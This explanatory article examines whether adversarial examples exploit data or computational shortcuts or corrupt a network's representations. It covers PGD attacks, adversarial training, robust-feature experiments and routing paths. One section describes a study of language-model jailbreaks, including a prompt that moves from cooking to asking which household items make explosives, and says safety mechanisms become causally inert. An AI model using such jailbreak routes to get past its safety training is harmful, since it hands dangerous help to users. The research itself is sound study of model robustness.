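# Do adversarial examples exploit shortcuts in a network's computation or corrupt its representations?

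## What adversarial examples are, and what the dispute is about

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The input is usually an image. For example, an attacker can shift every pixel of a dog photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly now outputs "cat". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and built such images for every network they tried. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change.

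The change has to be crafted, because random noise does far less damage. In one comparison on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the network when this happens. Some think the attack uses a shortcut, and others think it corrupts the network's internal representation of the image. Both phrases are less precise than they seem, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean.

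### Attacks and budgets

Suppose a network sorts small colour photographs into dogs and cats. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. This is the format of CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the output for image x is far from the correct label y.

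The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. The most common rule caps the change to each pixel value separately, so with a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. Under this rule, an altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value and the network labels x + δ incorrectly. The cap is meant to keep the alteration from changing the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph uniformly grey, and no classifier could be expected to label the result correctly.

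Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for why such a small budget is enough. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker changes each of n inputs by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same. For the dog photograph, 8/255 times 3,072 is about 96, so the sum moves as far as it would if 96 inputs of average weight had gone from 0 to 1.

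That reasoning led Goodfellow and colleagues to a one-step attack which moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The standard attack today, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats the idea in smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each of the image's 3,072 numbers would raise the loss. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so every number moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any number that has gone past the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Without the projection, seven steps in one direction would add up to 14/255. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses fell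 in a narrow range. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and PGD became the usual benchmark.

The same formula gives a defence. Adversarial training runs the attack during training and fits the network to the attacked images with their correct labels:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender then minimizes the resulting loss. In the study, from 2017, an ordinarily trained network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained one reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Some explanations of adversarial examples predict this drop in clean accuracy.

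Attacks also transfer, so an image built to fool one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and fed them to a network with layers of 100 units. The second network's error rate was 20.3%, whereas larger random noise caused no errors. Attacks transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. This is hard to explain by accidents in one network's weights alone.

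### Inside the classifier

Each layer of the classifier takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, called its activations. That list, treated as a vector, is the layer's representation of the photograph.

People who study these vectors use the word "feature" in two senses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, such as the one along which an image network's activity rises when a floppy ear is in view. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, adds the causal condition that changing the feature's activation must change the related behaviour. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) instead defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a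 number. The activation along a direction in a layer is such a function, but many such functions correspond to no direction in any layer, so a result about features in this second sense is not necessarily about the inside of a network.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In an image classifier, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit that detects dog heads by combining features such as eyes, snout, fur and tongue. A path is a single chain of connections within a circuit, such as the one from a snout detector to the dog-head detector and on to the output.

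Researchers use linear probes to find out what a layer's vector contains. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict an image's label from one layer's activations h, without changing the network itself. On ResNet-50, a deep image network with a thousand possible labels, the probe's error was 99% at the input and 94% after the first block of layers, then fell almost steadily with depth to 31% at the last block. A probe's failure on an attacked image in an early layer is therefore little evidence about the attack's effect, because the probe would probably have failed on the clean image too.

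### Three claims under two labels

The word "shortcut" covers two separate claims, and "corruption" makes a third.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. A network trained on photographs of cows in meadows may learn to detect grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance once the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned location. A data shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being what people mean by the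 label. The paper suggests that one can "at least partly" see adversarial examples as a consequence of learning such shortcuts. On this view, the attack reverses a pattern that the network relies on and people do not notice.

A network can fit that definition however it computes its output from its input. The cow classifier, for example, could compute "grass" through the same layers it uses for everything else. A computational shortcut is instead a route through the network that determines the output while bypassing the processing that normally determines it. On this account, the layers that recognise ears and snout still function normally, and the attack changes the output through another route. The pattern that activates this route may predict nothing in ordinary photographs, in which case there is a computational shortcut but no data shortcut.

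The corruption claim is that the network ends up in a state where the activations of some layer have changed so much, or in such a direction, that the correct content can no longer be read from them. It does not address the origin of the weakness or the route by which the network reaches that state.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To establish that an attack exploits a data shortcut, researchers have to show that the pattern it flips also predicts labels on unmodified photographs, ideally by training a new network on that pattern alone and testing it on such photographs. If the perturbations fool the original network but a new network learns nothing from them, that would count against the claim, at least for those attacks.

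The test for a computational shortcut is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. If the suspected path carries the attack's effect, putting its clean activations into the attacked run should restore "dog", and putting its attacked activations into the clean run should produce "cat". Both results would also occur if the path were the one the network normally uses, so showing that it is a shortcut also requires evidence that it contributes little to the decision on ordinary photographs.

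To test for corrupted representations, researchers can train a probe on clean images, apply it to attacked ones, and check whether it becomes less accurate at a layer where it had worked. The comparison should include images with random noise of the same size as the attack, since any change to the input disturbs the activations somewhat.

### What "intact" can mean

One fact constrains the whole dispute. In a feedforward network, where activations pass only from input to output, each layer is a fixed function of the layer before. Had an attack left the activations of some layer exactly as they were, every later layer would have computed what it computed before and the output would still be "dog". So if the output changed, the activations changed at every layer on the way. (The argument is about whole layers. In a network with parallel branches, one branch can stay exactly the same provided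 that another does not.)

So an attack can't succeed without changing the representation. Calling the representation "intact" can only mean that the right content can still be read from it, which leaves open what does the reading.

Information theory does not settle the question, because its standard measure, mutual information, counts everything an ideal decoder could extract, however hard the extraction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw code of the image file. A person could use only the picture to recognize the lion in time to escape. They add that a layer can never hold more information about the label than the layer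 before it, so any benefit from deeper layers must come from making the information easier to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this to representations, noting that a vector can hold a great deal of information about the label but encode it so nonlinearly that a simple decoder can extract almost none of it.

A person looking at the attacked photograph still sees a dog, so the information is in the pixels, and a powerful enough decoder might recover it from many of the network's layers. If that were enough for a representation to count as intact, hardly any attack would count as corrupting one. Researchers therefore usually use a linear probe trained on clean images, which is weak enough that its failure is informative.

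A probe's success is harder to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings, and Barez and colleagues distinguish between what can be decoded from a layer and what drives the network's behaviour. A probe that still outputs "dog" shows that the information is there, but interventions are needed to test whether the network uses it.

The last layer is a special case because the final step of an ordinary classifier is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, which is already a linear probe. In a successful attack, that sum comes out wrong. A new probe trained on the same layer with the same labels and loss would tend towards similar weights, and so towards the same mistake. Arguing that the last layer is intact therefore requires a probe that uses the activations differently, and a reason to prefer it to the network's own.

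### A worked case with two numbers

Suppose the last layer of the dog-and-cat network has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the output score is h₁ − 10h₂. A positive score means dog. A PGD attack on a dog photograph leaves h₁ unchanged and raises h₂ from 0.1 to 0.22.

| | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Network's label | Probe reading h₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | dog | dog |
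| Attacked photograph | 2 | 0.22 | −0.2 | cat | dog |

The clean vector has a length of about 2.0, and the attack moved it by 0.12, or 6%. Subtracting the same 0.12 from h₁ would have lowered the score from 1 to 0.88 without changing the classification. This is a small example of the weighted-sum argument. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights even when other signals are much larger.

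Someone who believes in data shortcuts might explain the weight of −10 by supposing that h₂ measures a faint texture that is stronger in cat photographs, say 0.1 for a typical dog and 0.3 for a typical cat. Training then gave h₂ a large weight because it predicts the label, and the attack added a trace of cat texture to a dog. But the numbers in the table are equally compatible with an h₂ near 0.1 for both dogs and cats. The large weight would then subtract about 1 from every score, which a constant elsewhere could offset, and would not affect ordinary accuracy. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proves a general version of this for linear classifiers. Tilting the decision boundary along a direction in which the data vary little can produce adversarial examples of any strength while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Such a weakness is not a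 data shortcut, because the pattern does not predict the label. Measurements of h₂ on ordinary photographs would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

Someone who believes adversarial examples exploit computational shortcuts would point out that h₁ stayed at 2. On this view, the processing that recognises a dog ran as usual, and the attack succeeded by changing h₂, the other input to the score. Setting h₂ back to 0.1 does restore the score to 1, but everyone in the dispute would predict that, because h₂ is the only thing that changed. The shortcut claim also requires h₂ to be a bypass, and on the clean photograph h₂ already contributed −1 to the score, against +2 from h₁. If h₂ contributes that much to most decisions and varies with the animal, it is part of the normal processing and "shortcut" is the wrong word.

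Those who think adversarial examples corrupt representations would object to the 6% figure because it weights all directions in the layer equally, and the network does not. Along the one direction that decides the label, the score fell from 1 to −0.2, so by that measure the content "dog" is gone. The representation may also be corrupted in a plainer sense. If h₂ stands for something definite, such as whiskers of a certain kind, then an activation of 0.22 indicates whiskers that are not in the photograph. One proposed cause of such false activations is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

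All three descriptions fit the same four activations. Part of the disagreement is plainly about terminology, because the representation of "dog" is intact if we read it from h₁ but not if we read it from h₁ − 10h₂. The rest is a factual question about real networks, where h₂ is learned from the training data and has a role in the circuit, and where an attack may well change h₁ too.

### Where the contrast comes from

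Both ideas go back to at least 2014. The paper that described accidental steganography also identified a flaw in the network's representation, which is that images with an immeasurably small visible difference can belong to completely different classes in it. The paper did not present the two ideas as conflicting.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues contrast shortcuts with corruption in a July 2026 paper on language models, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot past its safety training, and reported that successful ones are accompanied by a change in the paths that computation takes through the model. In their discussion, they write that this agrees with recent work showing that adversarial examples "exploit computational shortcuts rather than simply corrupting representations". Their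 results section includes a shorter version of this claim and credits the finding to mechanistic interpretability research. Both passages cite the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues.

Ilyas and colleagues filtered or relabelled training images, trained new networks on the results, and measured how well those networks did on ordinary test images. One of their constructions uses a network's next-to-last layer, but only to decide what to keep in each image. They did not trace routes inside the network, compare a bypass with normal processing, or test whether a layer's content survives an attack, so their paper does not show that adversarial examples exploit shortcuts in a network's computation. They conclude that vulnerability comes from patterns in the data that generalise well and that a small perturbation can reverse. This is the data-shortcut claim, and they state in a footnote that their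 findings do not exclude other causes.

Read strictly, the word "simply" in the sentence by Wagle and colleagues allows that attacks corrupt representations and also do something else. That is a much milder position than a choice between the two. Their jailbreaks are also not adversarial examples in the sense used for the dog photograph. One of their prompts starts with cooking, moves on to chemistry, and ends by asking which household items make explosives. This is a new request with a different right answer, whereas the right answer for the attacked photograph is still "dog". What they measured inside a language model may still be good evidence for rerouting there, but the 2019 experiments don't support it.

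## The view that attacks flip predictive but brittle patterns in the data

Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy. If a faint texture helps to separate dogs from cats, a network that uses it will do better than one that ignores it, and nothing in the loss function favors ears or snouts. Ilyas and colleagues base their data-shortcut claim on this reasoning. They argue that networks learn the visible patterns along with predictive ones that mean nothing to people, and that an attack reverses the latter. The resulting mistakes look bizarre to us because we never used those patterns.

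If attacks only exploited defects such as overfitting, better training might eventually prevent them. But if they exploit patterns that really do predict the label, a network without any defects could still be open to attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) draw roughly this distinction in *Discussion and Author Responses*, where they answer critics in the online journal Distill. They accept that some adversarial examples come from defects, but claim that removing the defects would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

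### Useful features and robustly useful features

The formal definitions concern a task with two classes, say y = +1 for dog and y = −1 for cat. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature f, which for them is any function of the image, so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. (Without the scaling, doubling f would double its apparent usefulness.) A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

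E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images and their labels. A useful feature therefore correlates with the label. It is also γ-robustly useful if the correlation is still at least γ after an attacker has done the worst possible to every image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

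Suppose a texture score averages all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph after flipping the signs of some of them. The typical dog scores +0.01 and the typical cat −0.01, and within each class the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Guessing the animal from the sign of the score is right 84% of the time. An attacker who can change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift the score by the same amount toward the wrong class. The typical dog then scores −0.021, and the guess is right less than 2% of the time.

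A shape score works the same way but is ten times as large, with typical values of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It is also right 84% of the time. The attacker can still move it by only 0.031, which leaves the typical dog at +0.069.

For linear features like these, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a convenient formula:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × (largest change in the raw score per unit of budget) ÷ (standard deviation of the raw score)

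The standard deviation here covers both classes together, so it is 0.0141 for texture and 0.141 for shape.

| | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, E[y · f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reduction under attack | 2.22 | 0.22 |
| Robust usefulness | −1.51 | 0.49 |
| Correct guesses, clean | 84% | 84% |
| Correct guesses, attacked | under 2% | 75% |

Shape and texture are equally useful for prediction, so ordinary training doesn't favor shape. Adversarial training does, because its loss accounts for the attacker's perturbations.

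### Filtering the training images

Experiments are needed to find out whether real photographs contain features like the texture score. Nobody can list the features of CIFAR-10 and sort them by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters. Most of their experiments limit the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, that is a change of about 0.009 to each, or a little over 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

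They built their "robust dataset" with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and treated the activations of its next-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each training photograph x, say of a dog, they picked another training photograph at random, whatever its class. They then altered this starting photograph over 1,000 gradient steps so that the robust network would respond to it as it responded to x:

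minimise over xᵣ the distance ‖ g(xᵣ) − g(x) ‖

Here g gives the activations of the next-to-last layer, and xᵣ is the altered photograph, which received the label "dog". Every feature the robust network uses should now indicate a dog. The other features come from the random starting photograph and have no connection with the label if the gradient steps do not change them, which Ilyas and colleagues state as an assumption.

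They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on unaltered test images. If ordinary training made networks fragile regardless of the data, this network should have been as fragile as any other. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter, which produced a "non-robust dataset". Its images still look to a person mostly like the random photographs they started from, so most of the labels seem wrong.

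| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attacked, length 0.25 | Attacked, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, and the control shows that the filtering procedure alone doesn't create this robustness. But the new network is still much less robust than the network used to filter its training images. Part of the gap arises because the new network was trained on filtered images and tested on ordinary ones. A closely related network, trained on filtered images that started from random noise, reached 62.49% accuracy under the weaker attack on new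 images filtered in the same way, compared with 48.27% on ordinary test images.

Later tests cast doubt on how much of the robustness is real. Ilyas and colleagues had tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different attack loss, and accuracy barely changed. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained several networks on the published robust dataset and tested them with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, some of which need no gradients. At a budget of about 0.5, a small convolutional network's accuracy was 63.7% under PGD but 0.5% under AutoAttack. They attribute the gap to overconfidence. When such a network classifies an input correctly, its confidence is so high that the gradient PGD follows almost disappears.

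Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that Tsilivis, Su and Kempe did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images, and that this makes a large difference. Their own supervised network kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5, which is poor by the standards of adversarial training but above zero and not far from the 21.85% in the table.

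Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a similar decline when they capped how much an attack could change each pixel. Their network trained on a robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy with a cap of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They suspected that non-robust features had survived the filtering, so they repeated it using this new network. The images came out looking like their random starting photographs, as they do with an ordinary network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset can't force a network to use robust features, because what counts as a feature depends on how the network processes the image. The robust dataset therefore supports the claim that the choice of training images affects how fragile a network becomes, but it doesn't show that the filtering removed the brittle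 patterns.

### Relabelling attacked images

To test what a perturbation contains, which the filtering experiments reveal little about, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on attacked images with the attacker's labels. For each training photograph, they picked a target class at random, ran 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network output that class, and relabelled the perturbed photograph to match. A dog perturbed towards "ship" became a training example of a ship. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like photographs with random labels.

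A new network trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with their true labels, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images and 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. There the new network reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for one trained on the original images.

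Engstrom and colleagues use a simple example to explain a loophole in the random-target design. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1, which makes it robust. Assigning labels at random breaks the feature's connection with the label, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the new label, so images labelled "cat" have slightly higher values on average. A network could learn this small difference, and it would do very well on clean photographs, where the feature is at full strength. The new network's success might then have nothing to do with brittle patterns.

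Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this could matter. He trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten features, one per class, taken from a robust linear model. He could establish the robustness of these features mathematically. The classifier scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but 87.9% is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Guessing would score 10%, so his features explain at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. He calls this a weak lower bound, since features from a deep robust network might explain more.

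Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed another dataset with this problem in mind, in which the target depends on the original class. Every image is labelled as the next class in the list, so dogs are labelled "frog" and cats are labelled "deer". The visible animal now predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learned to recognise dogs from these images would call every dog in the test set a frog. Leakage can't help here either. If cats and dogs swap labels in the example above, the attack moves cats from +1 to +0.9 and dogs from −1 to −0.9, and a network that learns the feature from the swapped labels will get every clean photograph wrong.

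A new network trained on the fixed-target images labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly and gave 16.2% the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy on true labels was 64.4%. Goh also tested his ten robust features on the fixed-target images and got 6.81%, below chance, as expected if robust features are misleading. He concluded that the fixed-target result is better supported and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of it.

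Another control makes the result more convincing. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-target dataset with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, which a small perturbation seldom pushes to the target. The network trained on these images gave true labels to only 5.8% of test images and shifted labels to 65.5%, so it had learned from the visible animals. The small perturbations that teach a new network the true classes are therefore those that fool an ordinary network, not small perturbations in general.

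In the earlier example with two activations, the attack raised h₂, which may or may not differ between ordinary dogs and cats. If it doesn't, a new network could still learn from relabelled images that a high h₂ means "cat", but this wouldn't help it classify clean photographs. The new network's accuracy of 43.7% means that much of what it learned from the perturbations was useful on clean photographs.

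How strongly networks prefer such patterns is less settled. Engstrom and colleagues stress that their network mostly followed the perturbation even though it could have learned from the visible animal. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-target experiment with standard PGD and a smaller network. With a cap of 8/255 per pixel, the new network gave true labels to 23.7% of test images and shifted labels to 40.4%, so it followed the visible animal more often than the perturbation. With a limit on the perturbation's overall length, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% on true labels, and 62.0% with random targets. All of these accuracies are well above chance, so the perturbations do seem to contain learnable patterns, but how strongly networks prefer them varies with the set-up. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve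 Robustness* (2024) offers some separate evidence that networks prefer them. Its experiments track, throughout training on two sets of digits and on CIFAR-10, how well networks classify images that represent only robust or only non-robust features. With ordinary training, the networks learned mainly the non-robust features.

The definitions have held up less well than the experiments. Goh points out that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can qualify as useful and non-robust, although nothing in it is both predictive and brittle. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow mixtures, but argue that their results rule mixtures out as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would flip only the useless part. In the fixed-target dataset,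 the robust part would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on that dataset would fail on the test set.

### Does the new network merely copy the old one?

The labels in these experiments come from attacks on a trained network, so the relabelled images carry information about that network. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argues that the new network is learning from the old one, a process known as distillation, and that the perturbations are incidental.

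To show this, he removed them. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and had it label all 50,000 training images. He threw away every image it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs, each with the network's wrong label. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

Wallace then trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

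Engstrom and colleagues accept the experimental results but dispute the interpretation. They say the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, because the result also holds when the two have different architectures. It can copy the old network's features, but they regard this as their own hypothesis restated. If the old network had classified a horse on grass as a "frog" because of the green background, a new network trained on that error would learn to associate green with frogs, which is correct often enough to help on the test set. If the old network's errors had come from patterns that predict nothing, copying those patterns would have produced a useless classifier.

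Wallace also has a toy example that seems to count against this reply. He gave 32 random points in a square random labels, trained a small network to fit all of them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, although random labels contain no pattern. But it was tested on the same points that the first network had memorised, so it could have succeeded by copying the first network's boundary. Copying a memorised boundary would not help on CIFAR-10, where the test images are new to both networks.

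Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool the original network just as reliably, but from which a new network learns almost nothing about the true classes. This is a more specific difficulty for the distillation account. If a new network needed only enough images labelled in agreement with the old one, any successful attack would work, so the content of the perturbation must matter too. Wallace is still right that this kind of learning doesn't require perturbations, and that the relabelling experiments belong to a larger family in which networks learn from each other's mistakes.

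### Transfer between architectures

If brittle patterns are in the data, networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones, and an attack on one network should work on others. This would explain the old finding that attacks transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

If this view is right, some architectures should also be better than others at learning the patterns that a ResNet-50 uses. Those architectures should be more accurate when trained on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50, and ordinarily trained networks of the same design should be easier to fool with attacks made on a ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that accuracy after training on the fixed-target images predicted how often attacks transferred. The relation also held when they counted an attack as successful only if the second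 network gave the exact label the attacker wanted.

The correlation is based on only five architectures, and it can't show that shared patterns cause the transfer. But it connects accuracy on clean photographs with the rate of errors on attacked ones, and the two had no obvious reason to be related. If the architectures had only defects in common, that would explain the errors but not the accuracy.

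### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a setting simple enough for proofs. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. One has its centre at μ and the other at −μ, and both have the same covariance Σ, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. If the directions are independent, with variances σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the best classifier takes the sign of

μ₁x₁/σ₁ + μ₂x₂/σ₂ + …

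The classifier gives a large weight to a direction with little spread, because even a small difference between the class centres is informative there. The attacker's budget limits the size of a step equally in all directions. A small step along a low-variance direction uses little of this budget but changes the classifier's output a lot, so such a direction is a non-robust feature.

The first theorem gives the cost of this mismatch. For an attacker who pays a penalty C for larger perturbations, instead of facing a fixed limit, the attack raises the loss of the ordinarily trained model by

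Σᵢ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − d

where the sum runs over the d directions. (The loss here measures how improbable the model finds the data, and is not an error rate.) For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With two directions and C = 10, variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of 0.47. Variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give 3.12, more than six times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the narrow direction.

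Adversarial training leaves the class centres where they are but changes the learned covariance. For small budgets, each variance σ becomes

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. When λ is very large the formula returns the true σ. At λ = 10 the variances 1.8 and 0.2 become about 2.0 and 0.37. For equal differences between the centres, the narrow direction used to get nine times the weight of the wide one, and it now gets about five times. The classifier gives up some of a useful signal because the signal is brittle, which would explain why adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues caution that the loss isn't inevitable, since in a closely related example a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and ordinary training fails to find it. They also prove that the gradient of the robust classifier can line up better with the direction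 from one class centre to the other, which fits the observation that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

The proofs show that the explanation is coherent, but they are weak evidence about photographs because Gaussian classes can behave in ways that images do not. For example, *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a linear classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker can still reach perfect clean accuracy on Gaussian classes, even when the attacks leave almost all of the training data effectively mislabelled, but nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

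### Where the brittle patterns sit in the network

These experiments use only the next-to-last layer, which already combines whatever the earlier layers computed into a single vector. The results therefore fit at least two quite different networks. In one, the units that respond to fur and snouts also respond to the brittle pattern, so an attack on the pattern disturbs the recognition of the dog at every stage. In the other, the pattern has its own units and connections, the dog-recognising part works as usual, and the two signals combine only near the output. Either network could have learned from the relabelled images and produced an accuracy of 43.7%. The experiments show that the perturbations contain something predictive, but they don't identify it, and the new network may compute it through different layers from the old one.

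In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of attacks layer by layer, though they were trying to explain why some networks are better than others at repainting a photograph in the style of a picture. They divided the furthest that a small perturbation can move a layer's output by the average distance between the layer's outputs for two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of two older networks, AlexNet and VGG16, were almost as stable as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but their later layers were not robust. This suggests that the effect of an attack grows with depth in these two networks. However, the ratio measures only how far the activations move, and even a small movement can change the network's answer, as in the example with h₁ and h₂, where a movement of 6% was enough to change it from dog to cat.

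## The view that attacks reroute the computation

An attack on a dog photograph could succeed without weakening the units that respond to ears and snouts if it stopped those units from affecting the output. Similarly, Wagle and colleagues suggest that a model's safety mechanisms stay active during a successful jailbreak but become "causally inert", because the computation reaches the output by other paths.

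An attacker can't change a network's weights, so it may seem odd that the route can change at all. But many units pass a signal on only under certain conditions. The most common kind outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. Suppose a dog-head unit computes

dog head = max(0, 0.5 × ear + 0.5 − s)

where "ear" is the activation of an ear detector and s is the combined input from patterns that count against a dog. On the clean photograph, ear is 2 and s is 0, so the dog-head unit outputs 1.5. If the attack raises s to 2, the sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs zero. The ear detector is still at 2, and a linear probe on its layer could still find the ear, but the ear no longer makes any difference to the dog-head unit. Language models have a second kind of switch, called attention, which controls how much each position in the text takes from earlier positions.

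Some other route must then produce "cat". It could be the route that the network normally uses for cats rather than a computational shortcut.

### Routing paths in image networks

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for a small part of a network that reproduces its prediction on a single image. They worked with VGG-16 and attached a gate to each channel, which is one pattern detector applied across the whole image. A gate is a number λ that multiplies the channel's output. For each image, they adjusted the gates to

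minimise over λ ≥ 0: L( f(x), f(x; λ) ) + 0.05 × (sum of all gates)

The first term is small when the gated network gives nearly the same probabilities as the original, and the second pushes gates towards zero. All gates start at 1, and the channels whose gates are still open after 30 gradient steps form the image's path. On average, a path contained 13.5% of the channels. As a check, Wang and colleagues switched off the top 1% of each path, about 0.13% of all channels, and accuracy dropped by 33.84%.

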